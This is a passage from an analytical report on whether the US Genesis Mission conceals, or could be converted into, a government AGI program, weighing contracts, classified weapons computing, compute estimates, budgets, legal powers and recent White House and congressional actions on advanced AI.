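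The Department of Energy published contract templates for its funded projects in July 2026. They don't govern the December memorandums, and a team can negotiate changes, but they are the best public evidence of what the department wants from its partners. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) lets a company keep ownership of any model it brings to a project. The other partners get a free but "revocable, limited license" to use the model for the project only, and they need a separate license to keep using it afterwards.

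Ownership is harder to decide when a team fine-tunes a company's model, meaning that it trains the model further on data for a particular task. The template offers three choices:

- Whoever does the fine-tuning owns the new weights, but must still obey the license of the original model.
- The laboratory and its partner own the new weights jointly, again subject to the original license.
- The laboratory owns the model's design and training code, and its partner owns the weights for the task.

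Under all three, the government may gain rights to a specialized version but not to the general model it is built on. If a laboratory fine-tunes a company's language model to plan fusion experiments, the department could obtain a permanent license to the team's additions and still need the company's permission to run the finished system.

### Who controls the weights?

The companies control the weights of their general models. However, OpenAI's models run on Venado, a government computer, which presumably holds a copy of their weights because a computer must load a model's weights to run it. Someone with full access to that copy could run it without OpenAI's approval or train it further. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't say whether laboratory staff have such access.

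Even full access would give the government only a finished model. Under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition, a project is government-led if officials also decide when training starts and stops. OpenAI makes that decision for its own models. A laboratory with one copy would also fall behind as soon as the company trained something better, unless the company delivered that too. State control of weights would look different: officials would receive each new model as a matter of course, and could stop the company from releasing it. None of the Genesis agreements or company statements describes such an arrangement. (Company models on classified networks are part of the program's national security work, which the next section covers.)

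The department has more control over who takes part. Under the July template, it can demand the removal of a person or company that it considers a foreign security risk, and its decision is final. Companies owned or controlled by China, Russia or certain other countries can't take part. For two years after a project ends, a team needs permission to give unpublished results to foreign-controlled companies, although it can release them publicly.

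These rules protect research from foreign governments, but a secret AGI project would probably have stricter ones. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) states that a project's lead scientist does not have to be an American citizen or permanent resident. The funding template is for "unclassified, publicly releasable research", and recipients get no access to classified information.

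### Could the partnership itself be the disguise?

The evidence so far counts against the idea that the government is building AGI in its own laboratories, but it doesn't rule out the government using "AI for science" as a respectable way to subsidize private AGI. The government may not need to build anything itself, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are already trying to build AGI or something close to it. It could help them by providing scientific data, electricity, and difficult problems whose answers a computer can check.

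This version explains several facts that the original suspicion can't. If it is right, the budget is small because the companies pay for the training, and the government has no frontier model because the companies have them. The companies would donate so much because they would get something more valuable in return.

The claim is easiest to check for money. The department expects companies to receive at most about 20% of the funds that a project requests, all companies combined. The first competition had $293.76 million available, so their share would be at most:

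20% × $293.76 million = about $59 million

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. The whole $59 million would cover about 13 hours of that spending. Companies that receive research money must also pay at least 20% of the cost of their own part. Industry has promised the program $2.5 billion in services and other support. That figure may overstate what the services cost to provide, but unless it is more than 40 times too high, the companies are giving more than the $59 million.

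Electricity could be worth much more to the AI companies than grants. The program's challenges include data centers and the power grid, and Anthropic suggests using Claude to speed up the permit reviews that hold back new energy projects. If this works, AI companies, factories, and households will all benefit. But the administration openly promotes energy for AI, so it doesn't need a scientific program to hide that effort.

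### Problems whose answers can be checked

The national laboratories could help the companies train their models on difficult problems. The laboratories have scientists who could write tasks for reinforcement learning and software that could check the answers.

The department is collecting these tasks. On 7 August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which will produce scientific models with open weights that anyone can download. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with Arcee, an American company whose largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters. On the initiative's website, the department asks universities, companies and laboratories for scientific text and code for pretraining. For later stages of training, it asks for reinforcement learning tasks, tests, scoring guides and "verifiers", which are programs that check answers.

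Genesis-Science-1 is probably the closest thing in the program to a general model of the government's own. The department hopes that others will adapt it into laboratory assistants and "scientific copilots" in many fields, which requires broader abilities than predicting a material's behavior. A model that learns from text and code across the sciences could also be useful outside them. This weakens the argument that Genesis trains only narrow models.

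However, the announcement does little to support the suspicion that the mission is a disguised AGI program. The department advertised for contributors, set public deadlines and plans to let anyone have the weights, including developers in China. This doesn't fit a plan for state control, and neither do the open models that the Scientific Superintelligence Lab promised. The announcement also doesn't set a goal of matching the best commercial models.

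The initiative is also a strange way to subsidize OpenAI or Anthropic in particular, since all their competitors could download Genesis-Science-1 too. They would gain more from the tasks and checkers, which they could use to train their own models. Contributors state how others may use their material, so the frontier companies may get only some of the tasks.

OpenAI has a more direct source of information about scientific problems. One of its two campaigns, "An Atlas of the Machine-Accessible Frontier", would examine which scientific advances AI can make with existing knowledge, data and computing. Governments and scientists would learn where to use AI. OpenAI would also learn where its models succeed and fail, which would help it decide what to train them on next.

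### Has federal data trained commercial models?

Before the order existed, the Department of Energy had considered using its data to improve general models. On 13 November 2025 it published its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*. It asked whether partners would fine-tune custom versions of general-purpose models on federal data, or whether the general models would "be improved such that custom, fine-tuned versions will be unnecessary".

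The second option would fit the subsidy theory. If a company trained its main model on federal data, all its customers would benefit, and the government would have contributed directly to a more capable general AI. But the department may simply have been asking whether general models would soon be good enough without special training. Either way, it was seeking advice and had not chosen an option.

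In the request, the department also cited the 2025 tax and spending law and announced that it intended to develop "self-improving AI models for science and engineering". It repeated "self-improving AI models" in the funding template of July 2026. AI researchers often use "self-improving" for AI that builds better AI, which might be a route to superintelligence, but the term could also describe the Platform's loop of experiments and retraining. The request doesn't define it. The restriction to science and engineering fits the second meaning better, but anyone monitoring the program has reason to watch how the department uses the term.

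Some outside observers expected companies to get federal data. *White House Orders AI for Science*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes government researchers working with Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI to train models on proprietary federal datasets. The Department of Energy promises "high-fidelity data to train advanced AI models" on the program's website. Neither source establishes that these models are the companies' general-purpose models.

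The contract templates the department recommends are better evidence, and they mostly suggest that it doesn't want companies to train their general models on its data. A project team may use an outside cloud or AI service only if the service has controls that prevent its provider from keeping the data or training on it. Researchers can't upload protected or sensitive data to a generative AI service unless the data's owner agrees and the service has training on that data switched off.

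The bridge agreement may still leave a gap, because it gives the partners "unlimited rights" in any project information that nobody has marked as protected. A company could argue that these rights include training a commercial model. The separate data use agreement is stricter. It limits the use of a project's data and models to the project itself and to internal, noncommercial research, unless the partners choose broader terms for deployment. A company's rights would therefore depend on which contract it signed and how carefully the scientists marked their data.

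Companies may also be able to help without taking the data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* advised the department to build on fine-tuned language and reasoning models and give those models access to scientific data through an API, a controlled connection between programs. The models could then look up measurements as needed.

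Public data is different because companies have long been free to train on it. When Google used the Protein Data Bank for AlphaFold, taxpayers in a sense subsidized the company, but the archive they had funded decades before Genesis was open to every scientist.

There is good evidence that the department thought about improving general models and that companies learn from its scientists, but no comparable evidence that a company has trained a general commercial model on restricted federal data through Genesis. If one has, the subsidy theory would gain some support. But as long as the company directed the training and kept the model, the arrangement would be public support for private AGI rather than a state AGI program. If officials intended it, it would also be a form of the open race that the administration already advocates.

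### The dispute with Anthropic

The government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic gives some indication of who directs whom. Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military uses of Claude, and in February the president told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic's account of its work with the laboratories was written two months earlier, so it can't show how much of that work stopped or for how long.

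Under the contract templates, either partner can end a bridge agreement with 30 days' notice, and the company can revoke the license to its model. If a joint project with Anthropic ended this way, the laboratory's scientists would lose Claude and have to rebuild their tools around another model. Anthropic would lose a customer and a source of expert feedback, but it would keep Claude's weights and could continue training the next version.

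This resembles a typical quarrel between a customer and a supplier. The president could stop agencies from using Claude, but he did not control Anthropic's research. In a state AGI program, officials could have overruled the company, and they would have been reluctant to push away one of the few frontier developers. The episode doesn't rule out such a program, since officials could have continued with OpenAI and Google. But it makes a program that depends on all the leading companies much less plausible. Relations had recovered somewhat by September, when Dario Amodei's signature appeared on the president's order renaming AI.

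## Does the national security work hide an AGI effort?

The contracts and research awards that outsiders can inspect cover unclassified work. If the Genesis Mission contains a hidden AGI program, it is more likely in the classified work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA, a semiautonomous agency inside the Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear warheads, works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and supplies reactors to the Navy. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories do most of its research.

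### The security mission

The order, as published in the Federal Register, lists "production plants, and national security sites" among the resources the program brings together. Section 3(b) requires the Secretary to run the Platform under "applicable classification" standards. These standards protect information that is already secret, such as warhead designs, but don't make the whole Platform secret. Any system that served both weapons scientists and universities would need such a clause, so the clause is weak evidence of a hidden purpose.

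Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counted seven challenges on nuclear weapons and national security among the first 26, or 27%. The nine "emerging threats" challenges in the Department of Energy's July catalogue are also 27% of the total. Six of the nine are nuclear:

- designing components for conventional and nuclear weapons
- developing and certifying materials for the nuclear deterrent, including new ways to purify plutonium
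- using the results of weapons experiments in design and production
- responding to nuclear emergencies
- tracing nuclear material or bomb debris to its source
- detecting other countries' attempts to build nuclear weapons

The other three challenges concern biological threats, space and the security of software. The software challenge comes closest to general AI. Its agents would break a broad question about a program's behavior into smaller ones, choose or create tools to answer them, and assemble the evidence. This would take a model that is very good at reading and writing code, and companies already sell such models.

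The security work's share of the money could be higher than 27%. Of the $265 million that the 2025 tax and spending law provided for AI, $115 million (43%) went to the NNSA, which also has a large budget of its own. Some of the civilian research also has military uses. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a legal scholar who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that much of the science is dual use. For example, a particle accelerator can help show how particles behave inside a weapon.

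Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, has publicly described what he wants from the program. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), he wrote that the United States is not in an arms race with Russia or China but in "a capabilities race", with "advanced science and manufacturing" at its center. He wants to be able to produce new kinds of nuclear weapon quickly enough to discourage rivals from introducing their own. Many people will find that alarming, but it is not an AGI program, even though "a capabilities race" could sound like an admission that the government is racing to build more powerful AI.

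### General models on classified computers

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives with an armed escort brought the weights of a reasoning model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. It runs on the supercomputer Venado, which has 2,560 Nvidia chips for AI and simulation. By August, Los Alamos had moved the machine to a classified network. NNSA (2025) listed the purposes as studying how plutonium ages, safeguarding against biological threats, and doing other national security research.

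The agency has since used general AI to design hardware. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental vehicle for measuring the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. Williams wrote that engineers designed it on Venado and Livermore's El Capitan with "a frontier commercial AI model", which he did not name. The model's developer licensed it to the laboratories with safety limits configured for national security work. The computers have no connection to outside networks, so only the government sees the model's answers.

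The NNSA is also moving work to a classified cloud that it set up with Amazon Web Services. This is the first cloud with agency-wide approval to process secret nuclear weapons data, and it will host the agency's first Genesis projects, according to NNSA (2026).

General-purpose AI does run on secret government computers, as a reader who suspected a hidden AGI effort would expect. In the known cases, though, a company trained the model and the laboratories use the finished product. Scientists could train o3 further on weapons data, but data on one subject would not turn an older model into a leading general one.

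Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that in AI, for the first time on a really big scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here." Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, denied that it was building "Skynet", the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films. His denial is weak evidence, because an official in a secret program would say the same. The laboratory's dependence on OpenAI is better evidence against a hidden AGI effort, because a laboratory with its own frontier model would have had less need for OpenAI's.

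### Why weapons simulation needs accurate physics

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. To judge whether an aging or redesigned warhead would work, scientists simulate it and compare the results with new experiments and records of more than 1,000 past tests. A typical simulation divides the weapon into small cells and calculates how material, heat and radiation move between them in tiny time steps.

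Small errors can compound quickly in this kind of calculation. If an AI model replaced part of it and overestimated a quantity by 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps, the final figure would be about 2.7 times the correct value. The ability to discuss law or write a good essay would not reduce that error. Scientists need a model trained on reliable measurements whose results obey the laws of physics, even if it can do nothing else.

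The laboratories therefore keep their physics codes and use language models to operate them. *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) describes a Livermore system in which language models prepare the input files for a simulation code called MARBL, which then does the physics calculations. Similarly, a member of the Aires Tide team told AFCEA, a defense electronics association, that the team had connected AI to its existing modeling and simulation tools.

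General intelligence is still useful for this work. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes in the input files, and might flag a strange result or suggest a design that the engineers missed. So the NNSA has good reason to want the best general models, but it can license them for far less than it would cost to develop one. Williams seems to accept this. He said that all US government spending on AI is "a rounding error" compared with industry's, and that the government "can no longer set the pace", according to GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*.

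### Could a weapons computer train a general model?

Venado is too small for an AGI effort. Vox gives its speed as about 10 exaflops, or 10^19 operations a second, but that figure is for low-precision numbers. In the 16-bit format common in training, it would run at about a quarter of that speed. If a training run achieved 40% of the 16-bit speed, Venado would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models.

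El Capitan is a different matter. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second in the same format:

44,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.8 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (1.8 × 10^19) = 5.7 million seconds, or about 66 days

The government therefore already owns a classified machine that could do a training run of that size. The run would occupy the whole computer for more than two months, or a quarter of it for almost nine months. Weapons scientists at the three laboratories that use the machine would notice the lost time, though managers could tell them that another classified project had priority. As with the unclassified machines, a competitive model would also require many smaller experiments and methods that the companies keep secret.

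### The search for traces

A hidden program should leave traces in budgets, purchases, hiring and congressional oversight. The public evidence on these varies a lot in quality.

**Budgets.** The NNSA received $25.4 billion for 2026 and requested $32.8 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Almost half of the $7.4 billion increase is for modernizing the production of warhead materials and parts, although an increase that size could pay for a lot of AI. The agency's entire 2026 budget is about a fifth of the $122 billion a year that Berg and Ho estimated for an AI Manhattan Project.

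The budget line most likely to pay for AI training is Advanced Simulation and Computing, which funds the weapons supercomputers. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, Williams (2026) asked Congress for $910 million for the program and mentioned Genesis in the same passage. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every eight days in the third quarter of 2026. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Tables* (2026) show the program's funding at Livermore, which operates El Capitan, falling from about $297 million to $233 million over the three budget years they cover.

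The Department of Energy's long-term projections are less informative than they look. They show weapons funding rising from $28.0 billion in 2028 to $29.7 billion in 2031, without a sudden jump. But every main account grows by about 2% a year, so officials probably applied a formula rather than planning each year's work in detail.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) publicly announces its large computers. In July 2026 it named the builder and chip platform of two new machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, and expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Vox reports that one is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. The announcement did not include the number of chips, so outsiders can't calculate how large a model either machine could train.

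Federal officials have also adopted a public plan for another supercomputing complex at Los Alamos, and critics are already challenging its use of water and electricity. A new data center would be difficult to keep out of public records. GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, covers 28 NNSA construction projects that cost at least $100 million each, and a big AI data center would cost far more than that.

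The NNSA would leave fewer traces if it rented Amazon's classified cloud to train a model, because it would not have to buy chips or build anything. The agency has not published the cloud's capacity, and a large bill could look like ordinary spending on information technology. Congress provided $688 million for that budget line in 2026, and the agency requested $935 million for 2027. That budget could plausibly hide a modest project, but it is much too small for a national one.

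The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request* reports that the Energy Department lost 3,050 federal employees last year and plans to increase staff by 3.5%. These figures are weak evidence about an AGI project because they count federal employees, and most laboratory scientists work for contractors. Los Alamos has around 18,000 employees, so hiring 300 AI researchers would increase its staff by less than 2%. If those researchers came from frontier AI companies, their departure would be easier to notice. Public accounts of AI at the weapons laboratories mention visits from company staff but no large move of well-known researchers.

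NNSA officials answered questions at five congressional budget hearings in April and May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's list of what members asked about includes plutonium production, construction costs, Iran and nuclear testing, but not AI. Members may have had no concerns about AI, or may have asked about it in closed sessions. Congress has heard about AI in other settings. A Trump nominee told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers that the NNSA uses AI to maintain and modernize every warhead in the stockpile, according to The Washington Times (2025). Kratsios also testified on Genesis before the House science committee in July 2026, as MeriTalk reported.

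Some nuclear watchdogs think this is not enough. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Project Genesis at LLNL* calls the program at Livermore "the Next Oversight Gap" in its title. The gap is real, since no outsider can look up who used El Capitan last month.

What a search can establish therefore depends on the size of the program.

| Trace | Program on the scale of the Manhattan Project | One training run on an existing weapons computer |
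|---|---|---|
| Budget | Searchable; public NNSA accounts are far too small | Not searchable; the cost would fit inside normal computing funds |
| Chips | Partly searchable; sellers' customer records are private | No new purchase to find |
| Power and buildings | Searchable; the sites would be enormous | No new site to find |
| Hiring | Searchable through departures from companies | Mostly not searchable; a small team could go unnoticed |
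| Congress | Some members would have to approve the money | Members with clearances could ask, but the public might never see the answers |

For the items in the left-hand column, finding nothing is real evidence against a hidden program. Outsiders cannot check most of the items in the right-hand column, so they can conclude almost nothing from failing to find a secret training run.

### What the Manhattan Project precedent is worth

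The strongest objection to this search is that it would have missed the original Manhattan Project, because Congress funded that project while knowing almost nothing about the work. Congress still funds secret work through classified annexes, parts of defense and intelligence legislation that the public can't read. Finding no sign of an AGI effort in the NNSA's accounts therefore doesn't rule out one funded through those annexes.

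An AI Manhattan Project at $122 billion a year would be hard to hide in classified budgets. The government publishes only the total of its intelligence budget, which was about $106 billion in fiscal 2024, and the project would cost more than that. Secret military programs could supply some of the money, but taking that much from them would cause shortages that many officials would notice.

The project would also be harder to hide than the atomic bomb was. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, told Vox that few people understood nuclear energy in its early days, and that governments could tightly control uranium and plutonium. In AI, he said, "everybody knows what's going on", and much of the work is open source. The leading researchers and the chips are in private companies, whose staff and investors follow one another closely.

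The precedent shows that a hidden AGI program is possible, not that one exists. Classified annexes would exist with or without such a program, so they are no reason to become more suspicious. They do make the clean public record weaker evidence against one.

A search of public records that finds nothing is stronger evidence against a huge hidden program than against a small one. For illustration, a reader might start with a 5% chance of a huge program, 5% of a small one and 90% of none, and think the search would miss a huge program 5% of the time and a small one 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a huge program falls to about 0.3%, while the chance of a small one falls only to 4.7%. If the reader concludes from the wartime precedent that the search would miss even a huge program half the time, the chance of a huge program still falls to about 2.6%.

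A secret AGI program could also exist outside the Energy Department, such as in an intelligence agency or the Pentagon (the next section covers the Pentagon's planning for AGI). Genesis would then be its disguise only if Genesis supplied the computers, data or staff. Members of Congress with the right clearances are best placed to check. They could ask the NNSA which projects used the most time on El Capitan and the classified cloud, and whether any of those projects trained a general model.

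## Could it be turned into a state AGI program later?

If Genesis is a convertible base, no one is hiding anything: the program does applied science now, but this president or a later one could use its machines, sites and agreements to build AGI. The possibility of conversion means little by itself, because a president could redirect almost any large AI program. Its significance depends on how much officials would still need beyond what Genesis already gives them.

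### What a conversion would start with

| Requirement | What Genesis could supply | What officials would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Solstice, when it opens, and El Capitan, which could both do a training run of 10^26 operations | Many more chips for experiments |
| Secure sites | Weapons laboratories, classified networks and a classified cloud | Room for a project of several gigawatts |
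| Power | A department that works on reactors and the grid | The new power plants |
| Staff | Thousands of scientists, many already vetted for secret work | People who have trained frontier models |
| Companies | Agreements with most of the leading ones, though Meta was not among the first 24 signatories | The right to tell them what to train |
| Models | Licensed copies, and the open Genesis-Science-1 | The best general models and the methods behind them |
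| Goals | A list of challenges that officials can revise every year | Nothing |
| Money | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Over a hundred billion a year, for a project on the Manhattan scale |

A small conversion would be fairly easy. Officials could reserve Solstice for a few months and have laboratory staff train a general model on it. The result would probably be worse than the leading companies' models, because the staff would lack those companies' methods and experiments. To get the world's best model and decide who could use it, the government would need the companies' researchers, chips and weights. The Genesis agreements don't give it a right to any of these.

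### The legal routes

A new executive order would be the quickest route. The president could rewrite the program's goals to include a general model and tell the Secretary of Energy to set aside computers for it, and the department would have to obey. The yearly revision of the program's challenges might be enough for a small start.

An executive order can't appropriate money, though, and it gives a president little power over private companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. A president who seized OpenAI this way would face the same objection.

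A president would probably look to the Defense Production Act of 1950 for that authority. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and require companies to accept certain contracts and fill them before others. The DX rating that the US-China commission wanted for AI supplies gives contracts this kind of priority, but the Energy Department would still have to pay for the chips.

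The Defense Production Act applies more easily to chips than to models. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Advanced chips might qualify. Model weights are not obviously a "material", and an engineer who objects to a government contract can resign. A 2023 Biden executive order used the act on AI developers, but only to make them report on their largest training runs, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

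Congress could fund such a program through an appropriation and attach new legal powers to it. But both chambers have just refused the $1.2 billion the administration requested for the office supporting Genesis, so approving a request a hundred times larger would take a big political change. A shock could cause one, such as a Chinese system that clearly outperformed the American ones. Congress could also put the money in a classified annex, although $122 billion a year would be hard to hide there.

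Nationalization would give the state the most control, but it would be extremely expensive. The Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funding at about $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost about $3.4 trillion, enough to pay for Berg and Ho's cheaper AI Manhattan Project for 28 years. The government could pay less if it bought only part of each company or if a takeover lowered the companies' value, but many of the researchers might leave.

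### Where the government plans for AGI by name

The order that created Genesis doesn't mention AGI, but a defense law passed a few weeks later does. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual military policy law, required the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same deadline in a July 2025 bill (U.S. Congress, 2025). Although Congress dropped AGI from the name, the committee's duties still mention it. Lawfare points out that the law doesn't define the term.

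The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence"
- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from frontier models and agents to brain-inspired computing
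- assess what adversaries are doing with AI, including any pursuit of AGI
- study how advanced AI would affect military networks and commanders
- prepare a strategy for using it, with safeguards that let people override it
- develop defenses against an adversary's use of it

None of these tasks is to build AGI. But the strategy must include "broad resource requirements" for money, staff and infrastructure, so if the committee decided that the Pentagon needed its own system, the strategy could include a cost estimate for it.

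The law names 13 committee members, all senior defense officials. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The defense secretary can add representatives from the armed services, defense innovation centers and other parts of the department. The Energy Department has no seat, and Congress did not mention Genesis in that section of the law.

It is unclear whether the committee has done anything. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had established it or that it had met, though the law doesn't require an announcement. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Depending on when it started, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defense secretary in March to stress the committee's importance for competition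 with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

Some members of Congress want the Pentagon to do more about AGI. A House amendment drafted in June 2026 would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to study and prepare for AGI's effects on national security (House Rules Committee, 2026). This too would prepare for AGI regardless of who builds it. If the government later decided to build its own, the Pentagon would have done more of the planning than the Energy Department.

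### The June directives

The president signed two directives on advanced AI in June 2026, and only one of them gives Genesis a part.

The White House's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mainly about cybersecurity. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

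The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency run this system. The order doesn't mention the Energy Department, Genesis or AGI. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. A later president could replace the order, but for now companies can decline to take part, and those that join still decide what to train and when to release it.

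The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days later, is much more relevant. Under Section 4(d), the Secretary of Energy must work through Genesis "to develop capabilities for applying AI to national security missions", including with private partners. Like the order that created Genesis, the memorandum calls for applications of AI, and it doesn't mention AGI.

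Several of its other instructions would be useful in a conversion:

- Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to plan secure computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale".
- Agencies must form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI, which may include help with vetting staff and securing data centers.
- The Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must start exchanging data and models.
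- The government must begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts whom it can call on when needed.

Aschenbrenner's government project would need all of these, but so would a government that only wanted to run commercial models safely on classified networks. The memorandum's stated policy is closer to the latter. Agencies are supposed to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and may develop their own where security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable. A determined official could use that exception to justify training a general model, though Congress would still have to fund it.

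The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. This would give officials more control over the copies they use but none over the company's next training run.

Outsiders can't see everything the president has ordered. The memorandum called for a classified annex, also due by 3 September, and didn't require officials to publish the computing plan. An unpublished document like these could contain an instruction to convert Genesis. The annex is weak evidence of one, because a policy on military and intelligence AI would probably have secret parts anyway.

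### The September accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day Trump renamed AI. Basu describes the one-page accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it.

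The accord came after a series of AI safety failures. That would have been a good moment for the government to demand control, but the president asked the companies to police themselves. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves room for future "laws or regulations". News accounts of the accord don't describe any role for Genesis.

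Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That article also lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among the members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds the vice president and the treasury secretary. Neither report names Energy Secretary Chris Wright as a member, though the lists may be incomplete.

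An intelligence chief leads the "Super Intelligence Force," but its work so far looks more like light supervision than the beginning of a state AGI program. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. The Force could still help convert Genesis into a state program, because it gives the White House a group of senior officials who could coordinate a takeover if the president wanted one. The Energy Department would not necessarily be in charge of that takeover.

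### The argument over nationalization

Nationalizing AI companies became a political issue in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to Genesis. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the public can't leave it to a few very rich owners. He attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. As he reads it, regulators would step in only when a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He also points to an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman writes that people outside the companies can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or a way to promote the product.

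That last point is a good argument for inspection, but inspection doesn't require state ownership. Independent auditors with real access could tell the public what the companies are building. State ownership might make this harder, since the government could classify models it owned.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, from a "soft" form in which it takes shares or a portion of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the large AI companies, and Thierer cites reports that senior Trump officials held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Thierer opposes both forms, arguing that officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches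 deserve support and that competition does this better. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations, and notes that some proposals for government involvement come from AI companies themselves.

Thierer's argument is strongest against a single national AI company and weaker against a small, non-voting government stake, because the firms would still compete. Such a stake also wouldn't create a state AGI program, because a government that only collected dividends from OpenAI would not direct its training or acquire its models.

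### A bill that names the Energy Department

The closest thing to a proposal for using the Energy Department in this way is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill doesn't name Genesis, which began eight weeks later. Its sponsors want to control dangerous AI rather than win a race to build it.

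The proposed Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a program to test every AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a system without complying. The department would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". In its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomes the bill as a foundation for governing advanced AI.

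If the bill became law, it would fill some of the gaps in the first table. The department would have a legal right to the companies' weights, a staff that understood them, and a plan for taking over the companies. A later government could use these to build AGI, even though the bill's sponsors meant them for oversight.

But the bill's threshold is already out of date. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the department would have no right to test them under this definition. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The minimum fine of $1 million a day is less than 1% of Anthropic's daily spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the ban on release would matter more to the company than the fine.

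### Signs of a conversion

More race language would tell us little. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, already proclaims that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and presents Genesis as the flagship program for science. Another supercomputer or another agreement with OpenAI would also fit the applied science program that exists now. These events and documents would be more informative:

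| Date | What to check | What would suggest conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026, when the stopgap budget expires | The next spending law | Money for the Energy Department to train a general model |
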